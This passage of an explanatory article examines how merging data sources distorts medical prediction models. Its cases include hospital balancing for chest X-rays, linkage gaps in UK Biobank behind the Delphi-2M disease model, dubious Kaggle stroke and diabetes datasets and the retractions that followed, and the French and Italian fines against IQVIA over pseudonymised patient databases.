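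Of the 47 comparisons in which the second hospital had done harm, balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45. In only 33 of these, however, did the balanced pair outperform the original hospital alone. In the other 61 comparisons, where the second hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse than leaving the data unbalanced in 26. The next table shows how often adding each dataset gave a lower worst-group accuracy than using one hospital. The counts follow from percentages in the article:

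| Dataset added | Lower without balancing | Lower with balancing |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 16 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| PadChest | 12 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| CheXpert | 10 of 27 | 8 of 27 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 9 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| All | 47 of 108 | 21 of 108 |

Balancing therefore more than halved the number of harmful additions, and it helped most where the prevalences differed most. Much of the harm it did cause came from discarding images. When the researchers kept all training sets the same size, balancing did worse than not balancing in 16% of comparisons, down from about a quarter. Compton and colleagues did not try the alternative of keeping every image but giving some more weight during training.

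Balancing can also fail because knowing the hospital may still help a model interpret an image, even when the hospital does not predict the disease by itself. Balancing also changes the meaning of the model's probabilities. After balancing, the model would give the patient at Hospital B a probability of 56%, although the true figure is still 9%. The higher figure may be useful for finding suspicious X-rays, but anyone who wants to tell the patient the actual risk has to subtract the 2.51 from the log-odds again.

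### Training a model to ignore the source

Other methods use the source labels to remove hospital information from a model's features. Zhang (2026) adjusted the features so that a second network could no longer easily identify the hospital from them (*Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*). *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* reports that, for one pathology model, the AUC for recognising the hospital fell from 0.948 to 0.579, close to chance, while the AUC for the disease fell only from 0.982 to 0.961.

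Removing information about the hospital from the features does not guarantee better predictions elsewhere. Luu and Tuchinov tried four removal methods on brain scans, and none improved recognition of the scan type in a new dataset. Information about the dataset and the scan type was so closely tied that removing one damaged the other. Rahbar found that removing site information did no harm when a model predicted a single label, but it made models worse at outlining the parts of the brain.

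Results for pathology are more encouraging, though mixed. *Do Center Biases Propagate?* found no consistent benefit from ComBat, a common method that adjusts the average and spread of each feature at each centre. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained the models themselves, which raised every model's score by 0.048 to 0.366 on an index of how far its features reflect biology rather than the hospital. Kömen and colleagues found that more robust models and later corrections greatly reduced diagnostic errors caused by differences between hospitals but did not eliminate them.

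The methods seem worth trying when a developer has data from many sources and can test the model on one left out of training. A lower score for recognising the hospital is not enough evidence that the methods work.

### Reporting results for each hospital

Reporting each hospital's results separately shows who would be harmed by using a model, although it does not repair the model. The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, a contest to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, provides an example from patient records. Teams trained their models on intensive-care records from two American hospital systems, and the organisers tested them on new patients from those two and from a third system that had supplied no training data. Teams gained points for timely alarms and lost points for missed cases and false alarms. The best possible score was 1, and a model that never raised an alarm would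 score 0. The winning model scored 0.433 and 0.434 at the first two systems but −0.123 at the third, where by this measure raising no alarms would have been better. This failure was not visible in its overall score of 0.360. The scores do not show whether the cause was a difference in prevalence, treatment or record-keeping.

A developer of an X-ray model should report, for each hospital, at least the share of sick patients the model detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. The developer should also report the results of a model trained on one hospital's X-rays alone, because without that comparison readers can't tell whether adding the second hospital's X-rays improved the model.

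Some of the groups will be as small as the ethnic groups discussed earlier. Only 0.31% of the PadChest images show a collapsed lung, so a test set with a tenth of the images would contain about 31 cases. Developers should publish the number of cases with each result, and may need to set aside a larger share of cases for testing when a disease is rare.

These analyses depend on a column in the merged file that identifies the source of each image. Compton and colleagues could divide patients into four groups and balance the hospitals because they had kept the four datasets distinguishable. If they had combined the images under shared labels and discarded the source, the average accuracy would have looked the same, but nobody could have found the 47 comparisons in which a group of patients was worse off.

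## A disease-prediction model trained on linked UK Biobank records

Merging can also hide which source a record came from when all the records belong to the same person. UK Biobank is a study of about 500,000 British volunteers who joined between 2006 and 2010, when most were aged 40 to 70. It links what they report about themselves to their medical records. *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers* (Shmatko, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi-2M, a model trained on these linked histories to predict a person's next diagnosis and when it will occur.

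Delphi-2M is a small model similar to the language models behind chatbots, but it uses a person's diagnoses instead of words. Its input is a list of diagnoses with the person's age at each, plus sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. It predicts a daily rate r for death and for each of more than 1,000 diseases. The chance of the event within a year is 1 − exp(−365.25 × r).

The team trained Delphi-2M on 402,799 participants and checked it on another 100,639. Its average AUC for the next diagnosis was about 0.76. It performed about as well as established risk scores for heart disease and dementia, but a single blood test was better at predicting diabetes.

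### Which records exist for each person

The diagnoses came from self-reports, general practices, hospital admissions, and cancer and death registries. *Health-related outcomes data* describes how UK Biobank staff combine most of them in one file. They translate the codes from each source into a shared set of disease codes, then keep the earliest date recorded for each disease in any source. Shmatko and colleagues added the cancer diagnoses themselves.

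The sources cover different people and different years:

| Source | People covered | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report | Whole cohort | Only what people remembered and chose to report |
| General practice | About 230,000 | Ends in 2016 or 2017, depending on the data supplier |
| Hospital admissions | Whole cohort | Starts around 1981 in Scotland but around 1997 in England |
| Cancer registries | Whole cohort | Cancer only |
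| Death registries | Whole cohort | No deaths before recruitment, since everyone joined alive |

UK Biobank warns researchers not to assume that linked data are complete.

The merged file has a field for the source of each diagnosis, so a researcher can find out where a recorded case of asthma came from. If no diagnosis is recorded, there is no source to check, and the person may never have had asthma or may have been treated for it by a family doctor whose records UK Biobank does not hold. Mild and early disease is the most likely to be missed this way, because UK Biobank can often detect it only from general practice data.

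Linked records can also be incomplete. Darke, Cassidy and colleagues (2021), in *Curating a longitudinal research resource using linked primary care EHR data*, looked at participants whose general practice records were being collected when they joined the study. The practice records had a matching diagnosis for 94% of those who said they had diabetes, but only 72% for high blood pressure and 56% for stroke. Some people may have misremembered, but treating a missing diagnosis as evidence of good health would be as much of a mistake here as with kidney disease in N3C.

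### Higher predictions for people with hospital records

Delphi-2M's input did not include the source of each diagnosis. Shmatko and colleagues checked whether its predictions still depended on the source of a person's earlier diagnoses. For each disease, they calculated the share of records that came from hospitals. They then measured how much higher the predicted rate was after a person's first hospital record.

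For diseases found only in hospital records, the predicted rate was on average ten times higher in people who already had other hospital records. Hospitals made 93% of the diagnoses of septicaemia, a dangerous blood infection, and the model predicted it at eight times the rate in people with any other hospital data as in people without. Diagnoses that mostly came from the same source also had more influence on each other's predictions.

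Part of this is probably real. People who have been in hospital are sicker on average, and septicaemia often affects people who are already seriously ill. Diseases recorded mainly in hospitals also tend to be more severe, so this measurement cannot separate the effect of the source from the effect of severity. UK Biobank has hospital records for the whole cohort, so someone with no recent hospital record has usually not been admitted with a new illness. Shmatko and colleagues accept that some of the associations may reflect how patients move through the health service, but conclude that others come from the incomplete data.

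The pattern for general practice is harder to attribute to severity. Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the model's developers, said in an interview for *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* (Borfitz, 2025) that people whose diagnoses came only from general practice got higher predictions for conditions mostly seen there. Fitzgerald said that this could be a problem in other populations but "actually helps the model to be better at predicting". The pattern can improve predictions within UK Biobank and still cause problems elsewhere, because UK Biobank's training and test data have the same gaps in linkage.

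Antal, Csutora and colleagues (2026), in *TRAIL-UKB*, found the same kind of learning inside a later model. They trained the model, which was inspired by Delphi-2M, on 5.1 million diagnoses from UK Biobank, again without the source labels. They then broke down its internal calculations into several thousand features, each active for particular kinds of record. Some features corresponded to the source of the diagnosis. One was active almost only for self-reported illnesses dated 1 July, apparently a placeholder for unknown dates. When the researchers changed those dates to 15 June, the feature switched off every time.

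Unlike the original Delphi-2M, this model receives calendar dates, so the original may not have the July feature. But such features can affect a medical prediction. Antal and colleagues used their model to identify people with treatment-resistant depression, and one of the ten influential inputs they chose to show seemed to reflect how many of a person's diagnoses came from general practice.

### Two people with the same health

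Suppose that two women born in 1945, one living in Glasgow and the other in Leeds, were each treated in hospital for appendicitis in 1990. Neither has been in hospital since, neither mentioned the appendicitis when she joined UK Biobank, and the study has no general practice records for either. The Glasgow woman's history contains the diagnosis because the Scottish hospital records cover 1990, while the Leeds woman's history is empty because the English records start later.

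Suppose both women have a 2 in 1,000 chance of septicaemia in the next year. If the model predicts 0.5 in 1,000 for someone with no hospital record, and the eightfold increase applies in full, it will predict 4 in 1,000 for the woman in Glasgow. It then overstates her risk by a factor of two and understates the other woman's by a factor of four. A clinic that offered extra checks to everyone with a predicted risk above 3 in 1,000 would invite only the woman in Glasgow.

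A model can learn such a gap from people who are all equally healthy. Imagine 100,000 people aged 45, each with a 2 in 1,000 chance of septicaemia, of whom only half are covered by hospital data:

| Group | People | Real cases | Cases in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, with an earlier hospital record | 10,000 | 20 | 20 |
| Covered, no earlier hospital record | 40,000 | 80 | 80 |
| Not covered | 50,000 | 100 | 0 |

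In the merged file, the last two groups look the same. Together they have 80 recorded cases among 90,000 people, or 0.89 per 1,000, compared with 2 per 1,000 among people with an earlier hospital record. Septicaemia therefore appears 2.25 times as common in people with a hospital record, although the real risk is identical. If c is the share of people without a hospital record who were in fact covered, here 40,000 out of 90,000, then:

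apparent ratio = real ratio ÷ c

With this much missing coverage, a real ratio of 3.6 would appear as 8. The true value of c in UK Biobank depends on the year, and should be close to 1 for recent hospital data but very low for England in the 1980s. Delphi-2M receives ages but not calendar dates, so it cannot directly distinguish a 45-year-old in 2010 who has never been admitted from a 45-year-old in 1985 whose admissions are missing.

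The distortion could be larger for diseases that only family doctors record. UK Biobank has general practice data for about 450 of every 1,000 participants. If 405 of those have at least one diagnosis from their practice, then only 45 of the 595 people without one have practice data. The apparent ratio would be about 13 even if the real ratio were 1.

### The test on Danish records

The best evidence for the model comes from Denmark, where Shmatko and colleagues ran Delphi-2M, without retraining it, on the histories of 1.93 million people aged 50 to 80. They used records up to the start of 2016, skipped a year, and compared the predictions with the diagnoses people received in 2017. The average AUC was 0.67. A test in UK Biobank with the same one-year gap gave 0.69. The earlier figure of 0.76 is not comparable because it includes diagnoses that followed soon after the previous one. The model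 tended to predict the same diseases well in both countries.

The Danish histories came from the national hospital register and the register of causes of death, which cover the whole population. Differences in whose records were linked could therefore hardly help the model there. The test makes it very unlikely that Delphi-2M had learned little except which British records were linked, because its AUC would then have dropped towards 0.5.

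The Danish result does not show that the source effect is harmless. A Dane with a hospital record really has been in hospital, so a model that raises its predictions for such people will still rank many of them correctly. AUC also depends only on the order of the predictions. If every prediction were eight times too high, the AUC would be the same, but the risks a doctor gave patients would be badly wrong. Checking for this requires comparing predicted and actual rates of illness, separately for people with and without earlier hospital records.

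The Danish data did not include general practice records, so the test provides little evidence about illnesses that family doctors usually diagnose. The test also did not cover a country where linkage is as patchy as in UK Biobank, and patchy linkage is what could give two equally healthy people different predictions. The Danish data also lacked smoking, drinking and body mass index, which alone could have lowered the AUC, so the small drop does not isolate the effect of the data source.

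The statistician Mark van de Wiel, writing in *From Data to Diagnosis* on the blog of the Dutch statistical society (VVSOR), praised the Danish test but had doubts about other parts of the evaluation. During training, the team inserted "no event" entries into people's histories, on average one every five years. Van de Wiel argues that these make the model look better at predicting for healthy people. Delphi-2M also gives no range of uncertainty with its predictions. He thinks insurers and health planners will find it more useful than doctors will, because chance errors average out over large groups, but he warns that biases in the training data do not. If one region's records are more completely linked than another's, a forecast could show more disease there for that reason alone.

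The same question applies to other multi-disease models. Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, reports that its 2026 model ALADYNOULLI transfers across health systems. According to Topol, its developers worked hard to correct for selection bias by giving some people more weight than others. Weighting can make volunteers resemble the general population, but it cannot recover diagnoses from records that were never linked. Parsa, Jee and colleagues (2026) trained models for 15 diseases on blood proteins in UK Biobank and tested them on Finnish and American cohorts. They report in *Generalizability of proteomic risk prediction across biobanks reveals dependence on phenotype definitions* that how well the models transferred depended on how the diseases were defined.

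### Recording when each source was available

The merged file lacks the dates on which each source's records start and end for each person. Darke and colleagues showed that researchers can largely reconstruct these dates for general practice records. The date on which someone registered with a practice is an unreliable start date, because 67% of participants had registered before their electronic data began, by an average of 11.2 years. A researcher who relied on registration dates would count those years as free of disease.

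Darke and colleagues' program sets the start of data collection at the first date when a test result or prescription appears together with a diagnosis or other clinical event. It treats collection as continuing until the person left the practice, and it bridges gaps of less than a year between registrations. It runs separately for each data supplier and then combines the periods, which are still inferences. Darke and colleagues also had to work out most units of measurement, and they found the data dictionaries for the practice records often unreliable.

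With these dates, a developer can exclude from the training data any period in which a disease could not have been recorded. In the example of 100,000 people, the developer would divide the 80 cases by the 40,000 people who were covered instead of by 90,000. The rate is then 2 per 1,000, the same as for people with an earlier hospital record, so the false association disappears.

Another option is to include the availability dates in each history given to the model. It could then learn that an empty history is weaker evidence that someone has not been ill when no general practice was linked. When using the model, a developer could enter every source as available for everyone, so that two people with the same recorded illnesses would not get different predictions just because their linkage differed. The Leeds woman's history would no longer count as proof that she had never been in hospital,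 although her appendicitis would still be missing from it.

Whether a model's inputs should indicate which data are missing depends on why they are missing. Gaps in UK Biobank's family doctor records come largely from arrangements with the companies that supply the doctors' software, and have little to do with participants' health. Missing blood test results are more closely related to health because doctors tend to order tests for sicker patients, as with C-reactive protein in N3C. In *Predicting Early Functional Decline from Longitudinal Laboratory and Vital Sign Trajectories* (2026), a study of 297,861 Americans, 32% of the people who later developed functional impairment had no albumin result, compared with 51% of the others.

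*ITU-DESC* (2026), a dementia risk score based on UK Biobank, filled each gap with a value drawn at random from other participants, so that the model could not easily detect which values were missing. The paper acknowledges that this may have added noise and weakened real signals.

Shmatko and colleagues made a similar trade-off to prevent a problem they had noticed in advance. UK Biobank asked about smoking and drinking when people joined, so no participant could have died before answering. A model could therefore have learned that the risk of death rises suddenly after someone answers a question about smoking. The team moved the dates of the lifestyle answers by a random amount, from 20 years earlier to 40 years later. They note that this probably also weakened the real effects of smoking, drinking and weight that the model learned.

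### Testing within one source

A developer can detect a source effect by reporting results separately for participants with and without general practice data, so that people are compared with others who have the same linkage. The developer can also take people who have both practice and hospital records, delete one source, and run the model again. Their health is unchanged, so any change in the predictions comes from the missing records, although some of it will reflect the loss of useful information rather than a shortcut.

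The developer should delete the whole source rather than scattered entries, because a missing source removes many related diagnoses and tests at once. Researchers at Penn LDI, a health policy institute in Philadelphia, found that methods that ignore such connections underestimate how much incomplete records harm a model's fairness.

Excluding people with thin records does not ensure that everyone left has both practice and hospital records. *Large language models are powerful electronic health record encoders* tested models on UK Biobank after removing participants who had no practice or hospital events before or after they joined, which left 387,464 people. UK Biobank has practice records for about 230,000, so many of those who remained must have had only hospital records. The rule also removes people whose records were empty because they were healthy.

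Researchers may soon be able to run a better test. In February 2026 the British government cleared the way for UK Biobank to receive coded general practice data for its participants in England, and UK Biobank expects eventually to have such data for all 500,000 participants. Researchers could then run Delphi-2M on the same people with and without the new records and compare both sets of predictions with later illness. They would also have to retrain the model before using it on the fuller data, because the absence of general practice diagnoses from a person's history would no longer mean the same thing.

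## Stroke and diabetes datasets of unknown origin

UK Biobank documents which sources supplied its records, although Delphi-2M never received that information. Some public datasets come with a list of variables but no record of whose data they contain or whether those people are real.

Kaggle is a Google-owned website where anyone can upload data for others to analyse. It hosts more than 550,000 datasets, according to The Medical Republic's *AI stroke, diabetes tools built on dodgy datasets*. Gibson, White and colleagues (2026) examined two of them, one on stroke and one on diabetes, in *Evidence of unreliable data and poor data provenance*. Their results cannot show how common such files are, because they chose files that were large, lacked clear provenance and had often been used in published disease prediction models. Adrian Barnett, one of the researchers, is planning an audit of 100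 Kaggle datasets to find out, according to Retraction Watch's *Kaggle removes problematic stroke dataset for copyright infringement*.

### What a list of variables leaves out

*A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework for Interpretable Pipeline Optimization* (2026) uses the Kaggle stroke file, which has 5,110 records with variables such as age, average glucose level and smoking status. The article also uses an older diabetes dataset and describes the people in it as 768 women of Pima Indian heritage aged 21 or over. It gives no such description of the people in the stroke file.

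Even a full list of variables can leave out what a model's developer most needs to know. *Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset* (2026), posted on the public repository Mendeley Data on January 2, 2026, has an entry for each of its 12 variables. It defines "avg_glucose_level" as the average glucose level in blood, but doesn't give the unit or the averaging period. The variable "stroke" is 1 if the patient had a stroke, but the entry doesn't state whether the stroke came before or after the other measurements. If it came before, a model trained on the file would be recognising people who had already had a stroke instead of predicting who will have one, and some of those people would since have given up smoking or started treatment.

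The repository has a field for the steps needed to reproduce the data. The contributors used it to list the columns again.

### The provenance checklist

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* is a 27-item checklist of what researchers should report about a prediction model. Gibson and colleagues checked the documentation of the two Kaggle files against nine items on provenance. They found nothing on when, where, why or how the data were collected. Both files scored 0 out of 9, according to QUT (2026), the Australian university that led the study.

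A score of zero does not prove that a file is fake, because a careless researcher could upload real hospital records without documenting them. An invented file with a convincing description could still score nine. Gibson and colleagues therefore also examined the data, and Retraction Watch's *‘Comically bad’ datasets used to train clinical models for stroke and diabetes* reports that they found thousands of duplicated records and very few missing values.

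Real medical records usually have gaps, as they did even at the best N3C sites. A researcher could honestly produce a complete file by deleting incomplete records or filling the gaps, but would have to document this. Gibson and colleagues could not verify the authenticity of either file and concluded that nobody should use them for research or patient care. They did not prove that anyone had invented the data.

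### From two files to 125 studies

Gibson and colleagues found 125 studies that had built prediction models from the two files. There was evidence that three of the models had been used in clinical practice. One model was cited in a medical device patent, and 86 review articles cited the models. Developers had built another 11 models into computer or phone tools, and The Medical Republic reported that two of these, both stroke risk calculators, were still online. Practical recommendations appeared in 67% of the stroke articles and 80% of the diabetes articles. No policy document cited any of the studies.

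At least some of the evidence of clinical use comes from the developers' own statements. Retraction Watch describes one article that said a hospital in Indonesia would use its model, another that claimed its model had successfully diagnosed a stroke, and a third whose authors said they were deploying theirs in a local heart clinic. A wrong prediction could deny someone treatment or lead to treatment they do not need, though none of these statements shows that a patient was harmed.

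Several articles named an origin for the stroke data, but they contradicted one another, so at least some must be wrong. Two referred to clinics in Bangladesh. Others credited clinical volunteers, health records from the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, or "prestigious healthcare organizations" including the World Health Organization. Barnett believes most of these authors were lying. Some may have guessed, or copied a guess from an earlier article.

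Other researchers paid little attention to what they had downloaded. In *Unlocking stroke prediction*, Sahriar, Mauya and colleagues argue that they needed no ethical approval because the stroke file is "well-known". In their data statement, they link to the stroke file but call it the Pima diabetes dataset.

Review articles make the problem harder to see. If ten articles report similar accuracy using the same file, their agreement shows only that they analysed the same rows, but a reader of the review may think the result has been confirmed ten times independently. Barnett calls this a "laundering effect", since few people go back to check the original data. In July 2026 a preprint defended its use of the stroke file by noting that more than 100 articles had used it. The authors had taken that number from Barnett's team, which had counted the articles to warn against the file.

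### Retractions and removals

*Scientific Reports* retracted a stroke study on April 13, 2026. In the *Retraction Note* for Hassan, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), the editors explain that the researchers could not provide further information about where the Kaggle stroke file came from or how accurate it was. On May 26 the journal retracted a study by Sheela Lavanya and Subbulakshmi (2026) for much the same reason. Both research teams disagreed with the retractions.

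By July 10, 2026, QUT had counted seven retractions among the 125 articles that used the two files, or about 6%. Springer Nature, Elsevier and MDPI had together published 31 of the articles, and all three publishers were investigating or had promised to.

Kaggle has removed a different stroke dataset, a collection of photographs called "Facial droop and facial paralysis image". The photographs were supposed to show people who had had a stroke, but many showed people with Bell's palsy, another cause of facial weakness, and some showed film stars. Barnett told Kaggle that the collection was "scientific nonsense", but this had no effect. He then traced four of the photographs to an article in a Canadian dental journal, in which several pictures appeared to show a child. The journal complained about copyright, and Kaggle had taken the collection down by July 2026. On June 29, *Scientific Reports*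 had retracted a study based on the collection.

The collection's web page now shows an error message with no explanation, so people who already have a copy will not learn from it what was wrong. The Kaggle stroke table was still online when Retraction Watch reported the removal. These are the three stroke datasets:

| Dataset | Contents | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke Prediction Dataset, on Kaggle | Table of 5,110 records | Still online in July 2026 |
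| Facial droop and facial paralysis image, on Kaggle | Photographs of faces | Removed by July 2026 over copyright |
| Clinical Stroke Risk Prediction Dataset, on Mendeley Data | Table of 22,419 records | Posted on January 2, 2026 |

The Mendeley table includes every variable that *A Reproducible Log-Driven AutoML Framework* lists for the Kaggle table, but it has more than four times as many records, so it cannot be an exact copy. It could contain the Kaggle records plus others, or it could come from a different source.

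Comparing the rows would probably show whether one table includes the other. If thousands of people have the same age, glucose level and body mass index in both, one almost certainly does. Spelling mistakes can also reveal a copy. The Mendeley description lists "Govt_jov" as a type of work, and two people are unlikely to make that mistake independently.

Until someone compares the two tables, researchers should not train a model on one, test it on the other, and call the result external validation. If the Mendeley table contained all 5,110 Kaggle records and were used as the test set, about 23% of the test data would be copies of the training data.

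### Merging clinical records with a telephone survey

In *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction*, Kishore and Navaneethan (2026) pooled a CDC telephone survey of 253,680 American adults with a file of 100,000 clinical records. They credit the clinical file to a 2020 book chapter, not to Kaggle. They list its variables and units but do not name a hospital or give dates of collection.

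The sources had little in common:

| Variable | Clinical file | Telephone survey |
|---|---|---|
| Blood glucose and HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over 2–3 months | Recorded | Filled in |
| Diagnosed high blood pressure; heart disease | Recorded | Filled in |
| Self-reported high blood pressure and high cholesterol; exercise; diet | Filled in | Recorded |
| Age | In years | In 13 numbered bands |
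| Diabetes | 8.5% | 13.9%, including borderline cases |

Kishore and Navaneethan filled each gap with the median of the known values in the training data. Everyone in the survey therefore got the same HbA1c and the same blood glucose, including about 35,000 people who had reported diabetes or borderline diabetes. For a yes-or-no variable, the median is the more common answer. If fewer than half of the clinical patients had diagnosed high blood pressure, every survey respondent was recorded as not having it, even those who had reported it.

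These constant values also identify the source, and the repeated HbA1c value alone is enough to pick out a survey respondent. The odds of diabetes are 1.7 times as high in the survey as in the clinical file, partly because the survey defines diabetes more broadly. A model can therefore use the source as a shortcut to predict diabetes, as with the X-rays from hospitals with different prevalences. Age could also cause problems, because a 10 in the survey means someone aged 65 to 69. Kishore and Navaneethan acknowledge that they left age on two scales.

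A model trained only on the clinical file had an AUC of 0.978, compared with 0.848 for the model trained on the merged data. Kishore and Navaneethan attribute the whole difference to filling in the missing blood tests. This probably overstates the effect, because the merged test data included survey respondents, whose diabetes is harder to predict without blood tests. A model trained on the survey alone had an AUC of only 0.782. When the researchers used the clinical model for everyone with real blood results and the merged model for everyone else, the overall AUC rose only to 0.850.

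The score of 0.978 is also less impressive because a model given HbA1c and blood glucose results, which doctors use to diagnose diabetes, largely reproduces the diagnosis.

Merging can also hide the signs that a file is unreliable. Suppose a doubtful file has 100,000 records, of which 5,000 are duplicates. Pooling it with 253,680 survey records that have no duplicates reduces the share of duplicates from 5% to 1.4%. Real survey data will usually have some identical rows, which makes the suspicious ones harder to pick out. The survey variables used here allow only 832 combinations of age band and yes-or-no answers, so many respondents differ only in body mass index, if at all. If missing values are then filled in, every column is complete, and an implausible lack of missing values in the doubtful file no longer stands out. If the merged file has no column for the source, a later user cannot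 remove the doubtful records.

Some researchers combine different kinds of data instead of stacking rows. *A multi-modal data fusion and real-time monitoring on stroke risk prediction* (Ramya Sree and Mohan Kumar, 2026) used a table of medical histories and a separate dataset of CT scans, and reported 99% accuracy. Combining a history with a scan can help a doctor assess a patient only if both belong to the same person, which can't be checked when the datasets have no shared patient codes.

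### Benchmarking and the appeal to wide use

A spokesperson for Kaggle told Retraction Watch that the site relies on users to describe the data they upload, and that the two files do not break its rules. The spokesperson said such datasets are for "benchmarking and development", not for medical research or decisions. Kaggle also defended synthetic (computer-generated) data as legitimate, and told Gibson that it was working on better ways to label such data.

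This is a reasonable defence of hosting the files, because students can practise on invented patients and programmers can use them to check that their code runs. But such a file is a poor guide to which algorithm best predicts real strokes. If its creator assigned strokes by a formula based on age and glucose, the algorithm that scores highest will be the one that best recovers the formula. Testing on held-out records from the same file will not reveal this, because the formula produced those records too.

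Researchers who use a dataset of unknown origin as a benchmark can at least say so. *Deep learning-based genetic disease prediction with Monte Carlo (MC) dropout uncertainty estimation* states that its authors could not confirm whether their 1,000 public records came from real patients, and it uses the data only as a benchmark. Many of the articles identified by Gibson and colleagues went further and recommended using their models on patients.

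Naeem Ramzan, who co-wrote the study retracted in April, answered criticism by citing 25 other articles that had used the same stroke file. He argued that its continued use showed that researchers in the field accepted it. This would be a good argument if any of the 25 had traced the data to a hospital. If none did, each new article that uses the file only increases the number that researchers can cite in its defense.

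### Checks on a doubtful file

Before training a model, a researcher can count exact duplicates in the dataset. This works best with precise measurements, such as glucose to two decimal places, because two patients will rarely match on all of them by chance. The researcher can also count missing values for each variable, including codes such as "Unknown", and compare the results with a documented survey of similar people. A reverse image search can find photographs taken from elsewhere, as it did with the facial droop collection.

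A file can fail these checks for innocent reasons, and a careful forger could produce one that passes. No analysis of the values can establish who the patients were, how they were selected, whether they agreed to share their data, or how doctors diagnosed their strokes. Someone who knows how the data were collected has to answer those questions.

More than a dozen articles since 2023 claim to predict blood type from fingerprints. They seem to rely on fingerprint images that came without blood type information, according to Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* (2026). Asking where the blood types came from could have exposed the problem, but inspecting the fingerprints more closely would not have.

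Gibson and colleagues want journals and repositories to make provenance reporting compulsory. Uploaders would then have to state where their data came from before anyone trained a model on it. Standards for dataset makers, discussed later, set out what to report. Someone also has to check the answers, since several authors gave false origins for the stroke file. A news feature from JMIR, a publisher of medical journals, contrasts Kaggle with the Manitoba Centre for Health Policy in Canada, which employs full-time staff to validate its data. Checking all 550,000 datasets on Kaggle this way would be expensive, but the site could start with the medical files that researchers cite most often. For the two files in this study, a prominent warning would be more useful than an unexplained error page, because it would also inform people who return to the page after downloading the data.

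## IQVIA's patient databases in France and Italy

Nobody could tell whose records the Kaggle files contained, but some commercial databases hold so much about each patient that someone could identify the patient even without a name.

IQVIA, an American company, analyses health data for drug makers and researchers. In 2026 the French and Italian data protection authorities fined its European subsidiaries over databases that merged records from thousands of pharmacies and doctors. France's CNIL imposed a fine of €5 million on May 26, and Italy's Garante imposed one of €7 million on September 23. In both cases IQVIA argued that its data were anonymous.

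The argument mattered because the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, does not apply to anonymous data. Data is anonymous if nobody can identify a person from it by means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR normally applies in full to pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. A company that holds pseudonymised health records needs a legal basis for using them, and must inform the patients and keep the records secure.

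### How the records reached IQVIA

The French case concerned two databases, LRX and EMR, and the Italian case a third, LPD. The table draws on CNIL's *Health data* (2026), PPC Land (2026) and EDPB's *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing*:

| | LRX, France | EMR, France | LPD, Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | About 14,000 pharmacies | 2,000 to 3,000 doctors | 800 family doctors |
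| Contents | Year of birth, sex, area, prescriptions | Year of birth, sex, family and social status, diagnoses, tests, vaccinations, sick leave | Year of birth, sex, location, diagnoses, prescriptions, tests, vaccinations |
| What one code connects | A patient's prescriptions over time | A patient's visits to one doctor | A patient's records over time |

The LRX database tracks 20 million patients. When a pharmacist records a sale, a module in the pharmacy's software copies the prescription details and the patient's sex and year of birth. It also turns the patient's national health insurance number into a code using a hash function, a formula that always gives the same output for the same input but is hard to reverse. An outside organisation hashes the code again, and a second organisation transforms it before the record enters the warehouse. These steps hide the insurance number well, but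 the same number always produces the same final code, so all of a patient's purchases are still linked.

In Italy, every participating doctor used the same practice software, and IQVIA paid for an add-on that copied patients' records from it (Rijo, 2026, *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*). The doctors got their software free in return. Every six months a file went to SIMG, a scientific society of Italian family doctors, for research. IQVIA converted a second stream of records into its own format and used it for studies that drug companies requested.

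The Italian records went back to 2001, and IQVIA had set no limit on how long it would keep them, according to imgpress' *Dati sanitari* (2026), which reprints the Garante's press release. The doctors stopped sending records in 2023, the year the Garante ruled against a similar database run by another company, THIN. IQVIA kept using the records it already had, though less than before.

### From a million patients to one

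With a million patients and 800 doctors, each doctor has 1,250 patients on average. Someone who knows a neighbour's doctor, sex and year of birth could narrow the search for the neighbour's record to about seven people, if each doctor's patients are spread evenly over two sexes and 90 birth years (1,250 ÷ 180 ≈ 7).

Suppose the neighbour also mentioned the date of a flu vaccination. If half of all patients have one each autumn, spread evenly over 50 days, each of the other six people has a 1 in 100 chance of sharing that date. The chance that none of them does is 0.99⁶, or 94%.

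| Known about the neighbour | People who match |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000,000 |
| Doctor | 1,250 |
| Doctor and sex | 625 |
| Doctor, sex and year of birth | About 7 |
| Doctor, sex, year of birth and one vaccination date | Usually 1 |

If the facts are unrelated to one another, the expected number of matches is:

people who match = people in the database × share with the first fact × share with the second fact × …

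Every share is less than 1, so each added variable makes the group smaller. Combining records therefore makes people easier to identify. A file with only the doctor, sex and year of birth would have left seven candidates, and a list of vaccination dates alone would have left 10,000. Someone with only one of these files could not have told which record was the neighbour's, but someone with the merged file usually could.

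The example assumes that the location data point to a single practice and that the database holds exact vaccination dates. Real patients are also spread less evenly across dates and ages than in the example. If a doctor vaccinates 80 people on one Saturday, that date is less useful for identifying any of them, while a patient aged 101 may be unique without any date. Rare treatments narrow the search even faster. In an earlier French case about the software group Cegedim, the risk of re-identification was particularly high for patients with rare prescriptions, and matching with location data could raise it further, according to law.co.il's *France’s High Court Clarifies the Boundary Between Pseudonymization and Anonymization* (2026).

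The lasting code makes a successful match much more damaging. Someone who finds the neighbour's vaccination can use the code to find all the neighbour's diagnoses and prescriptions in the database, some more than 20 years old. If patients received a new code each year, the same match would expose only one year of records. The lasting code also makes matching easier, because someone can combine facts from different years, and two people who share one vaccination date will rarely share three.

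### Why a low risk score did not persuade the Garante

A group of European data protection authorities set out three tests for anonymous data in a 2014 opinion. HSF Kramer's *French Supreme Court rules on pseudonymisation vs anonymisation* lists them as singling out, linkability and inference. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) describes how the Garante applied them to IQVIA's database. Under the Garante's approach, data that fail any one test are not anonymous.

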